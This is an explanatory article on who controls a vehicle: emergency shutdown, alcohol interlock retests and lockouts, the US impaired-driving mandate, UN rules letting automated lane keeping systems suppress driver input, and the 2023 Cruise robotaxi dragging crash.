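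3. Press the start button, with a foot on the brake if the car requires it.
4. Select Drive once the engine is running.

In a manual car, the driver presses the clutch pedal instead of selecting Neutral. If the whole sequence takes five seconds, a car at 100 km/h covers almost 140 metres. A driver close to a hard shoulder may do better to coast to it.

The steering becomes heavier without power assistance but should not lock. Under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 114, switching off the engine must not lock the steering unless the gearbox is locked in Park.

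NHTSA's 2011 proposal would have added the condition that only the driver may restart an engine that the driver shut down while the vehicle was moving. If the automatic stop-start system used at traffic lights restarted the engine after an emergency shutdown, it would undo the driver's command.

### How an alcohol interlock treats a moving car

Courts and licensing authorities can require people convicted of drink-driving to fit a breath alcohol interlock. NHTSA publishes model specifications that US states adapt, and Europe has a standard, EN 50436. The figures below are typical of US programmes, but details vary by state.

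Before starting the car, the driver blows into a handset for several seconds. A fuel cell in the handset produces a small electric current that rises with the amount of alcohol in the breath. The interlock blocks the starter if the reading corresponds to a blood alcohol level of about 0.02% or more. This threshold is a quarter of the usual US driving limit of 0.08%, partly because interlock programmes aim to stop people driving after any drinking.

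A sober friend could blow into the handset to start the car and then walk away, so the interlock requires a *retest*, usually within 5 to 15 minutes of the start and then at irregular intervals. The driver has several minutes to respond, which leaves time to find a safe place to stop. A retest can also catch a driver who drinks while driving or whose blood alcohol is still rising from a drink just before the trip.

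If the driver fails or skips the retest, the interlock records the violation and may sound the horn or flash the lights until the driver pulls over, but it does not stop the engine. Suddenly losing power assistance in traffic would probably make a drunk driver even more dangerous. Installers commonly connect the device only to the starter circuit, so even a faulty interlock cannot directly stop a running engine.

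Alcohol interlocks allow a driver to restart without a new breath test for a short period after the engine stops, often about two minutes. Without this allowance, a driver who stalls on a level crossing may not have time for the device to warm up and take a sample. The period gives the driver time to clear a junction but little time to drink. It is harder to decide whether the allowance should still apply after a failed retest. Withdrawing it keeps a drunk driver from setting off again, but it could also leave the car stopped in a live lane.

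If a driver fails the breath test before starting the car, the interlock locks the ignition. The first lockout usually lasts a few minutes, which also gives alcohol from mouthwash time to leave the mouth. Further failures lead to longer lockouts. After repeated violations or a missed service appointment, the device can enter a permanent lockout that only the service provider can clear. This lockout takes effect at a later start, when the car is parked.

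### The US mandate for impaired-driving technology

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, orders NHTSA to require every new passenger car to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit the car's operation. The technology may monitor how the person drives, detect a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, or do both.

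The law requires detection to be passive, which rules out today's breath interlocks, as Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* points out. One candidate, the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, would measure alcohol in the driver's normal breath or through the skin of a finger on the start button. Other systems would use cameras to track eye and head movements.

NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline for a final rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the programme's funding. In a February report to Congress, NHTSA wrote that detection around the legal alcohol limit still had an "unacceptably high" error rate, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column that opposes the mandate. In April, Representative Chip Roy introduced an amendment to repeal the requirement, Reason's *All New Cars Could Have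 Mandatory Surveillance Tech Unless Congress Stops This* (2026) reported. As of 24 October 2026, NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule, according to The Blaze. The law remains in force, but carmakers do not yet have a standard to meet.

Supporters point to the more than 10,000 people who die in alcohol-related crashes on US roads each year. In The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives to a drunk driver in 2019, says she hears every request for more time as a decision to let more people die. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which helped draft the law, opposes any system that collects, stores or sells driver data. The head of the industry group developing the alcohol sensor has promised that the data would never leave the vehicle.

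The law does not require a way to stop cars remotely, although opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and some fear that the government could use it that way. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects the "kill switch" claim in its headline. Privacy is a stronger objection, because many new cars already send data to manufacturers and insurers.

Representative Thomas Massie, who led the attempt to remove the funding, objects mainly to the risk that the car will misjudge the driver. In his example, a mother swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and her car then classifies her as impaired. He would rather put interlocks in the cars of convicted drunk drivers. That would spare everyone else the risk of a false refusal, but it could not stop a drunk driver without a conviction.

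### How many sober drivers a car would refuse

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a US carmakers' association, told regulators in 2024 that even one false alarm in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of unimpaired drivers a day. NHTSA's estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year, which The Blaze cites, makes it possible to check this. Counting one start per trip, and treating nearly all drivers as sober:

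- 227 billion trips a year is about 622 million starts a day.
- At one error in 10,000, that gives about 62,000 false refusals a day, or 22.7 million a year.
- A person who starts a car 1,000 times a year would meet one about every ten years.

These totals assume that every car has the technology. Each year's new cars make up only about a twentieth of the fleet, so the first year's models would produce around 3,000 false refusals a day. The Alliance's estimate of "thousands" fits this early stage but is too low for a fully equipped fleet.

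The same adjustment may explain a puzzling NHTSA estimate reported in the column, that a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. One error in 1,000 across 227 billion trips would be 227 million errors. A twentieth of that is about 11 million, which is within the reported range.

Whether 22.7 million false refusals would be too many depends on what they prevent and how long they last. If the technology saved 5,000 lives a year, a hypothetical figure of about half the present death toll, there would be about 4,500 false refusals for each life saved. That seems worthwhile if each refusal delays a sober driver by two minutes, but much less so if each one means a tow, or if some of the drivers are trying to escape a fire or an attacker.

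A second test could shorten most refusals. If errors were independent, two false alarms in a row would happen once in 100 million starts, or about six times a day nationwide. But if a system detects 90% of drunk drivers on each test, allowing one retry raises their chance of passing from 10% to 19%. Errors are also not independent in practice. A camera that mistakes a drooping eyelid for drowsiness will probably do so again a minute later.

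Alcohol sensors make most of their errors near the limit. Suppose a sensor's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. If the limit is 0.08%, the sensor would wrongly put a driver at 0.07% at or over it about 16% of the time, but would almost never do so for a driver who had drunk nothing. A camera or steering monitor could stop a driver who had drunk nothing just as easily as one slightly under the limit.

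Systems that judge how a person drives have a further problem, because they can collect evidence only once the car is moving. According to The Blaze, NHTSA has warned that stopping a vehicle in a traffic lane could have "significant unintended consequences". The law's wording allows a system to limit the car's operation instead, for example by capping its speed. The system could also refuse the next start after the driver has parked, as breath interlocks do, but it would need a similar allowance for restarting after a stall at a junction or on a level crossing.

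A lockout of this kind would also need a way to end. Jalopnik reports Massie's complaint that drivers have no clear way to regain the use of a car that has flagged them as impaired. Interlock programmes handle this with waiting times, new tests and a service provider who can clear the device. For the passive systems, NHTSA would have to decide how long the lockout lasts, whether a sober passenger may drive, and what a driver can do when the sensor is wrong.

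## Automated motorway driving: when driver input can be delayed or suppressed

A level 3 *automated lane keeping system* keeps a car in its lane on a motorway and controls its speed while the driver does something else. Whereas an alcohol interlock can refuse a driver only while the car is parked, this system may suppress the driver's steering at 130 km/h if it calculates that the steering would cause a crash. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of these systems, sets the conditions.

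A driver can activate the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original regulation capped its speed at 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023, permits up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it has a chance of reaching the hard shoulder.

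Germany had proposed the higher limit in September 2020, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020). Most countries that spoke were fairly supportive. Switzerland opposed the increase, partly because it was revising its traffic rules around the 60 km/h limit, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it either.

### An override "at any time"

Paragraph 6.3.6 of the regulation lets the system *suppress* a driver's input on any control, meaning reduce or cancel its effect, if the system has detected an imminent collision risk due to that input. The system can do this even though, according to the regulation's introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time".

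Suppose a driver looks up from a film, sees brake lights and steers sharply left towards a car in the next lane. If the system suppresses the steering input, the car stays in its lane and brakes. Otherwise, the driver's input overrides the automation and the two cars collide.

The two statements are compatible if the introduction describes the general rule and paragraph 6.3.6 an exception to it. The paragraph opens with "notwithstanding" and names the three override rules that it limits. The exception is narrow. It applies only when the driver's own input creates the risk, so the system can't ignore the driver because of a danger elsewhere on the road. The risk must also be imminent, which the regulation defines as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. For a car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent at about 130 metres. Suppression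 is also optional, so a carmaker can build a system that never suppresses the driver's input.

Taken literally, though, the introduction is wrong, because a driver whose steering has no effect cannot override the system at that moment, which may be when the driver most wants to. Three other provisions qualify the promise. A light touch on the steering wheel does not count as an override, the system may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, and after a severe failure the carmaker may use different override strategies, which it must declare and which the approval process assesses.

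The regulation also distinguishes an override, during which the system is still active, from *deactivation*, which switches it off and leaves the driver to do all the driving. An override often leads to deactivation, but a driver can override the system for a while without switching it off.

### Steering, braking and accelerating

The driver's controls do not all have the same priority.

| Driver's action | Effect on the car | Effect on the automation |
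|---|---|---|
| Steers firmly enough while holding the wheel | The driver's steering takes priority | Switches off, unless the system suppresses the input |
| Brakes harder than the system | The driver's braking takes priority | Switches off if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise issues a transition demand |
| Accelerates | May take priority, within limits | Same as for braking |
| Uses the indicator | None required | Issues a transition demand |
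| Uses the off switch | The driver takes over | Switches off if the driver has control of the steering |

A driver who brakes without holding the wheel slows the car but does not switch off the automation. The system keeps steering, because otherwise nobody would be, and issues a demand for the driver to take over. It issues the demand only when the brake or accelerator moves past a threshold, so brushing a pedal doesn't trigger it.

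Under the braking rule, the car in effect follows the stronger of the driver's and the system's commands. If the system is braking at 3 m/s² and the driver asks for 5 m/s², the car brakes at 5 m/s². If the driver asks for only 2 m/s², the car continues braking at 3 m/s². The driver can also use the brake to hold a stationary car in place, even if the system tries to move it.

Pressing the accelerator is a weaker override than steering or braking. Under the regulation, the driver's steering and braking "shall" override the system, but accelerating "may", and it must not make the system break its other rules. At 60 km/h, for instance, the system has to keep at least 26.7 metres behind the car in front. If the driver presses the accelerator to close that gap to 10 metres, the car may not respond while the automation is active. The driver would have to take over first to drive that close.

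The difference makes sense because braking usually lowers the energy of a crash and accelerating raises it. But it can hinder a driver who has a good reason to speed up, such as a lorry approaching quickly from behind.

The off switch is also protected against accidental use. The regulation gives a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs as examples. A driver reaching for the switch in a hurry could make the same mistake as the Lexus and Toyota drivers who tapped their ignition buttons, although the driver can take back control faster by steering firmly. The switch must be permanently visible while the system is active.

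When the automation switches off, the car must not automatically change to another function that continues to steer or control the speed. Otherwise, a driver who had just taken over could wrongly believe that the car was still driving itself or that it had stopped helping. The car may provide brief steering assistance that fades out to ease the handover, and emergency braking and stability control stay available.

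In 2020 the carmakers' international association, OICA, proposed clarifying the deactivation rules and the definition of an imminent collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The 2023 text states explicitly that suppressed steering does not switch off the system, but it still has no equivalent wording for suppressed braking or accelerating. The natural reading is that a suppressed pedal input is not an override and so does not switch off the system either.

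### Why it matters where the driver is looking

The steering threshold must specify both a force and a duration, and it must vary with factors including the driver's attentiveness. Under the United Nations rules, a driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or moving their head mainly to attend to driving.

The regulation sets no thresholds in newtons or seconds, so the carmaker chooses them and has to justify them during approval. Two approved cars could therefore require quite different efforts, and a driver used to one would discover this only when taking over the other. Presumably an attentive driver needs less force, since a sleeping driver can slump heavily against the wheel.

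Once the system has issued a transition demand or begun a minimum risk manoeuvre, an attentive driver can also end the automation by taking hold of the wheel in response, without having to steer against the system.

*Availability* is a looser test of whether the driver could take over, and the car applies it throughout the trip. Someone reading a message on the central screen can be available without being attentive to the road. The car must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate body movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second.

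A camera can misjudge where a driver is looking or which way their head is turned. Sunglasses may hide the driver's eyes, and a driver leaning forward to look past a windscreen pillar may seem to have turned away. The driver should still be able to override the system by applying enough force for long enough, but the error could add a delay when the driver needs the car to respond at once.

### Delayed deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre

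If there is an imminent risk of collision, the system must perform an *emergency manoeuvre*. It can brake with the car's full force and, in some designs, steer around the obstacle. Paragraph 6.2.5.3 allows the system to delay deactivation until the risk has passed.

The most likely reason for this rule is that a startled driver could switch off the automation by mistake. If the car is braking hard for a stopped lorry, for example, the driver might grab the wheel and stamp on the accelerator instead of the brake. Holding the wheel while accelerating would normally switch off the automation, including its braking. The permitted delay lets the car finish braking.

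The regulation sets no time limit on the delay, but the time the car needs to stop usually limits it. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 130 km/h stops in about 4.5 seconds, and the risk of hitting a stationary lorry ahead then ends.

A delay in deactivation does not by itself prevent the driver from overriding the steering. If the next lane is empty, a driver who steers firmly into it should still get priority over the system's steering while the system continues to brake. Paragraph 6.3.6 allows the system to suppress the driver's steering only if it detects that the input would cause a collision, for example with a car in that lane. In either case, the driver may be unable to stop the automatic braking.

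Another paragraph allows the driver to end an emergency manoeuvre by deactivating the system. This power is weak because the permitted delay means the system might not act on the command until the danger has passed, when the manoeuvre would have ended anyway.

### From a transition demand to a stop at 130 km/h

A transition demand consists of a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car also shuts off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens. It must escalate the demand within four seconds and, if it is moving, add a warning the driver can feel.

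If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s² except very briefly.

At a constant 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres a second, or 361 metres in the ten seconds before the manoeuvre. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes about 9 seconds (36.1 / 4) and about 163 metres (36.1² / (2 × 4)).

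| Event | From 130 km/h | From 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Transition demand starts | 0 s, 0 m | 0 s, 0 m |
| Latest escalation | 4 s, 144 m | 4 s, 67 m |
| Earliest minimum risk manoeuvre | 10 s, 361 m | 10 s, 167 m |
| Standstill at 4 m/s² | 19 s, 524 m | 14 s, 201 m |

The real distance may be shorter, because the car may slow down while it waits for the driver. It may also be longer, because the ten seconds are a minimum with no maximum set by the regulation, and four metres per second squared is an upper target for braking. A car that brakes at half that rate needs about 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop.

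For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. In the example, that means at least 524 metres before the exit.

A driver who falls asleep may get more time than the table suggests. The car can wait 30 seconds after the last sign that the driver is available before it has to give a warning, and the warning can last another 15 seconds before the demand. With the 19 seconds in the table, the total is 64 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers just over two kilometres. The car steers and brakes itself throughout, so this is less dangerous than falling asleep in an ordinary car.

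After a severe failure, the car may skip the waiting time and start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows this both for failures of the automation, such as the loss of an essential control unit, and for failures of the car, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Braking at 4 m/s², the car would stop within about 9 seconds and 163 metres, and it may brake harder than that. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, but has little time to work out what has happened. A driver who takes over after five seconds at 4 m/s² would be controlling a possibly damaged car at 58 km/h, in traffic that may be moving twice as fast.

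The car should stop where the risk is lowest. That may be the hard shoulder, or a live lane if traffic or a failure rules out a lane change. A lane change should not normally start in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, which gives other drivers some warning. By then, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h has slowed to 87 km/h, so it may have to cross a lane of faster traffic.

### After the stop, only the automation is locked out

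When the minimum risk manoeuvre ends, the automation must switch off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off by hand, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the automation until someone starts a new run cycle by switching the car off and on again.

These United Nations rules lock out only the automation, so a driver who wakes up in a live lane can drive away manually at once, provided the car still works. Restarting there is unnecessary and would waste time in a dangerous place. The driver can drive to a service area first and begin a new run cycle there.

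After this reset, the system starts in off mode. An automatic engine restart at the end of a queue does not count as a new cycle. The system can take over only if the driver has deliberately switched it on, is belted in the driver's seat and is available. The system must also pass its self-check, the data recorder must be working, and road and weather conditions must be suitable.

Requiring manual input makes sense because the car has stopped either because no driver was available or because something serious has failed. If it set off again by itself, it might carry an unconscious person back into traffic or drive with the fault that had forced it to stop. After an emergency manoeuvre, however, the car may drive off automatically, because braking for a deer, for example, doesn't indicate a problem with the driver or the system.

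The lockout is temporary and easy to clear, perhaps too easy for a driver who has just slept through every warning. The driver doesn't have to rest or talk to anyone. The lockout mainly requires them to be awake enough to switch the car off and on, then meet the conditions for activation.

If the driver is ill, leaving manual driving available does not help. The car stays where it stopped, possibly in a live lane, until someone else moves it. In that case, where the car stops matters far more than the restart rules.

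### When the detected collision is not real

Paragraph 6.3.6 depends on what the system "has detected", whether or not the detection is correct. Suppose a mattress falls from a van onto the motorway, and the automation fails to recognise it. The driver checks the mirror and steers towards the empty next lane, but a radar reflection from the barrier has caused the system to detect a car there. The system suppresses the steering, and the vehicle hits the mattress or the driver has less room to avoid it.

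The sensor in this example could be working as designed. A radar can misread a reflection without having failed, so it may pass the continuous self-checks for failures that the regulation requires. ISO 21448 covers this kind of insufficiency. The approval process does examine the system's overall safety, and the regulation requires an activated system to be free of unreasonable risk, so a system that often blocked harmless inputs should not gain approval.

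How often suppressing a driver's input would be a mistake depends on the driver as well as the sensors. In an invented example, the system detects 99 of every 100 cars in the next lane and wrongly reports a car in 1 of every 100 empty lanes. An attentive driver who has checked the mirror steers into an occupied lane in 1 of every 1,000 attempted lane changes, while a driver who has just woken up does so in 1 of every 5.

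| Driver | Chance that the next lane is occupied | Share of detections that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, has checked the mirror | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Has just woken up | 1 in 5 | 96% |

With the same sensors, the system would nearly always be right to suppress the sleepy driver's input, but it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven when it suppressed the attentive driver's. If it wrongly reported a car in only 1 of every 100,000 empty lanes, 99% of its detections would be real even for the attentive driver. Automated cars track objects with several sensors over many measurements, so their error rate may well be far below 1 in 100, but the regulation does not specify a rate.

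Wrongly suppressing the driver's input does no harm if the driver had no need to change lanes, but it can kill if the driver was avoiding something the system had missed. Heavy rain or low sun can cause both errors by hiding a real obstacle from the system and making it detect a false one.

The steering threshold has to take the driver's attentiveness into account, but the suppression rule does not require this. A carmaker could still consider attentiveness when suppressing input, for instance by suppressing a swerve from a driver looking at the screen but only stiffening the wheel for one watching the road. The rule allows this because the system may reduce an input without cancelling it. Simulator studies of blocked steering are relevant to whether drivers cope better with suppression or a stiffer wheel.

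A driver whose steering has no effect could try the brake instead. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's input normally takes priority, and braking is unlikely to create a new collision risk unless another vehicle is following closely. The off switch is less practical because at 130 km/h the car travels 36 metres during a one-second press, and the system may delay switching off if it has already begun an emergency manoeuvre.

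### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

UNECE Regulation 171 requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate level 2 driver assistance safely at any time. The driver can intervene by braking, steering, accelerating or changing gear.

This fits the division of labour, because a supervising driver is supposed to be watching the road already. A sudden swerve from that driver is more likely to have a good reason than one from a person who has just looked up from a film. The assistance is also not built to handle every situation, and if it could refuse the driver's steering, it could do so in situations it does not recognise. Emergency braking and similar systems in the same car can still intervene under their own rules.

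The car has to check that the driver is engaged by monitoring whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It warns an inattentive driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, comes to a complete stop. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring systems detect only physical signs, so they can't tell when a driver who is looking straight ahead is thinking about something else.

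Regulation 171 also requires the carmaker to disable the assistance for the rest of the run cycle if a driver remains inattentive for too long, at the latest once the car has begun more than one automatic stop because the driver did not respond. The driver can still drive by hand, as under Regulation 157. This lockout responds to a pattern of behaviour, while an automated lane keeping system locks itself out after a single minimum risk manoeuvre, even one caused by a burst tyre.

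Tesla does something similar with Autosteer, its lane-centring feature. If a driver keeps ignoring the warnings, Autosteer becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive, and the driver has to stop and select Park before using it again. Tesla has also suspended the feature for a week or longer for drivers who repeatedly trigger this lockout. A longer suspension stops drivers from clearing the lockout by pulling over for ten seconds, but it also takes a possibly useful safety aid away from people who tend not to pay attention.

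In January 2026, delegates endorsed more permissive rules for driver assistance, which would let cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group, called the technology risky in its headline. Drivers with their hands off the wheel would still be allowed to override the car at any time, but would need longer to do it. If moving a hand from lap to wheel takes half a second, a car at 130 km/h travels another 18 metres in that time.

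### User takeover in the new UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two sets of rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a draft UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a parallel global technical regulation for a partly different group of countries that includes the United States, Canada and China. Neither covers driver assistance, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

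The draft is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The Korea Herald counted 62 parties, so 13 objections would block it. A UNECE official expected it to take effect in January 2027. The parallel regulation does not bind drivers or carmakers directly, because each country must first bring it into national law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

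The new rules separate systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, from systems that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that a system with a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control, to prevent confusion about who is driving. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", much as an automated lane keeping system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre.

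The system therefore hands over control only when it classifies the driver as ready. This guards against giving control to someone half asleep, but it could also delay a capable driver whom the camera misreads. Gaze still seems to be part of the test. A proposed amendment to the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to a gaze directed to the area relevant to driving.

AUTOCRYPT describes handovers that the system requests, but not what happens when a user grabs the wheel without being asked. Suppression matters in the second case, so a readiness check on requested handovers does not settle whether the driver or the system would prevail in the mattress example.

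The new framework also puts more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A carmaker that wanted to suppress driver input would presumably have to show that the crashes this prevented outweighed those it caused, and could later check the claim against reports from the road. This could deal with false detections better than the bare permission in Regulation 157, but it depends more on how well the authorities examine the argument.

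A proposed amendment to the parallel regulation, in a separate GlobalAutoRegs entry also titled *ADS* (2026), keeps the familiar deceleration figure of 4 m/s² in a table on reaching a mitigated risk condition.

The requirements on driving performance specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what state it ends in. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake applied and possibly its hazard lights on. Someone in a driver's seat needs only a small extra step to release the brake and drive off, but a passenger in a vehicle without pedals or a steering wheel may have no way to do either.

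## Driverless taxis: who may make a stopped vehicle move

A driver can take the wheel after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but a stopped driverless taxi depends on its software, the company's staff or emergency crews to move it. In October 2023, a San Francisco taxi operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, moved when it should have stayed still and dragged an injured woman along the street. More recently, city officials have complained that taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stay stopped while blocking traffic or an ambulance.

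### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side across Market Street on a green light. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal had paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

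The most detailed account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. It contains a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Time after the car hit the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
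| Within 5 s | Remote assistance connects to the car |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a fault and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The car then dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and stopped with a wheel on her leg. She survived with severe injuries.

The legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both parts of the report present Cruise as favorably as possible. But the findings on the second movement went against Cruise, which had paid for them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

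### What the software inferred

After an impact, Cruise's software had to determine whether the car had hit something, what it was and where it had touched the car. The software correctly detected a collision, although it had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds earlier. This did not affect what the car did next, because the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person.

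The software got the point of impact wrong, because it relied on the positions its sensors had recorded for nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

The software registered a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one, and triggered an *outermost lane stop*, in which the car drives to the lane nearest the edge of the road and stops there. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, keeping the car where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a valid stopping place and the car started moving to find one.

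The car probably would not have moved without both errors. With a correct map, the software should have found that the car had already completed its outermost lane stop, even after misjudging the impact.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore sees the crash as a reminder to look for functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers. The specification allowed a car that might have just hit a person to drive on if the impact seemed to be at the side. That is risky even when the software locates the impact correctly, because a person knocked down by the side of a car can fall under its wheels.

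A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others as her body resisted the car's movement, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 metres).

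### How a fault decides where the car stops

That malfunction put the car into a *degraded state*, Cruise's term for reduced driving ability after a failure. Cruise had five of these states.

| Degraded state | What the car can still do | How it gets back to the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work until the end of the shift | Drives itself |
| 2 | Finish its trip under tighter limits | Drives itself |
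| 3 | Pull over at the side of the road | Field staff retrieve it |
| 4 | Slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions | Field staff retrieve it |
| 5 | Stop quickly in its own lane | Field staff retrieve it |

A car that has lost more of its functions is likely to stop in a worse place. A car in state 3 can still look for a space at the kerb. A car in state 5 has completely lost its main driving functions, so looking for a space would be dangerous. It stops in its lane and blocks it until somebody collects it.

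Exponent describes the car's final stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that the car is supposed to slow gradually in the state it had entered. The timing supports him, because the car took three seconds to stop and a hard stop takes about half a second, even from 7.7 mph.

### Why pulling over was the planned response

Cruise designed its cars to reduce "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). In many cases, the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic, and in others it was supposed to stop and stay where it was. The software chose between the two based on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and how severe it seemed.

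Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a taxi stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second collision and hold up buses and fire engines.

US engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the risk does not have to be minimal in any objective sense. A taxi at the kerb is less likely to be in another driver's way, but the short drive there can kill a person underneath it.

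Koopman also suggests that public criticism may have influenced the design. Cruise taxis had already blocked streets in widely reported incidents and obstructed emergency crews, which caused tension with the city. He offers this only as a possibility, and Cruise redacted much of the relevant design reasoning before publishing Exponent's analysis.

### Waiting for a person to look

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. One later recalled seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

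Koopman argues that the Cruise robotaxi should have waited for remote approval before moving. His paper *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that this could have prevented the dragging.

The earlier expected-harm comparison for restarts supports this if *p* is now the chance that somebody is under the car or directly in front of it. *F* is the chance that moving would kill or gravely injure that person, and *W* is the chance of equally serious harm from waiting. In the invented figures below, *F* is 1 in 2.

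| Situation | *W* | Moving at once is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 30 seconds on a slow city street | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Waiting while an ambulance is stuck behind | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |

If a car has just hit something that might have been a person, *p* is far above 1 in 50,000, so the car should wait. If it has hit nothing and has a clear view of the road ahead, *p* could easily be below 1 in 50, so the car should move when an ambulance is behind it.

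The assistant must also see the relevant footage for the wait to help. The Cruise car first sent a three-second clip that covered only the collision. A 14-second clip followed about three minutes later but left out the dragging. Only the live connection showed the car moving. An assistant who sees only an empty road ahead could approve a pullover with a person still under the car. Koopman recommends that a car not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who may be underneath.

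Remote assistants can also keep a car still. A bystander called the emergency services, and crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash. The crews used the car's communication link to ask the assistants to hold it in place while they freed the woman. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services, although the assistants knew that the car had injured someone.

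### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 driverless systems in November 2023. It had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and promised to install it across the fleet before resuming driverless service.

Cruise described the result of the update but not the new logic. The update may have improved how the software locates an impact, or it may have made cars stay put after more kinds of collision. The second change would protect more people, because it would still work when the software misjudged where the impact was. Nothing in the filing indicates that cars would have to wait for remote approval.

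Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5% to 39%, so Cruise was not necessarily very unlucky.

The estimate looks worse as the business grows. Assuming each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have covered 47.5 million miles a year. That would mean roughly one such collision every two years at the lower rate and almost five a year at the higher one.

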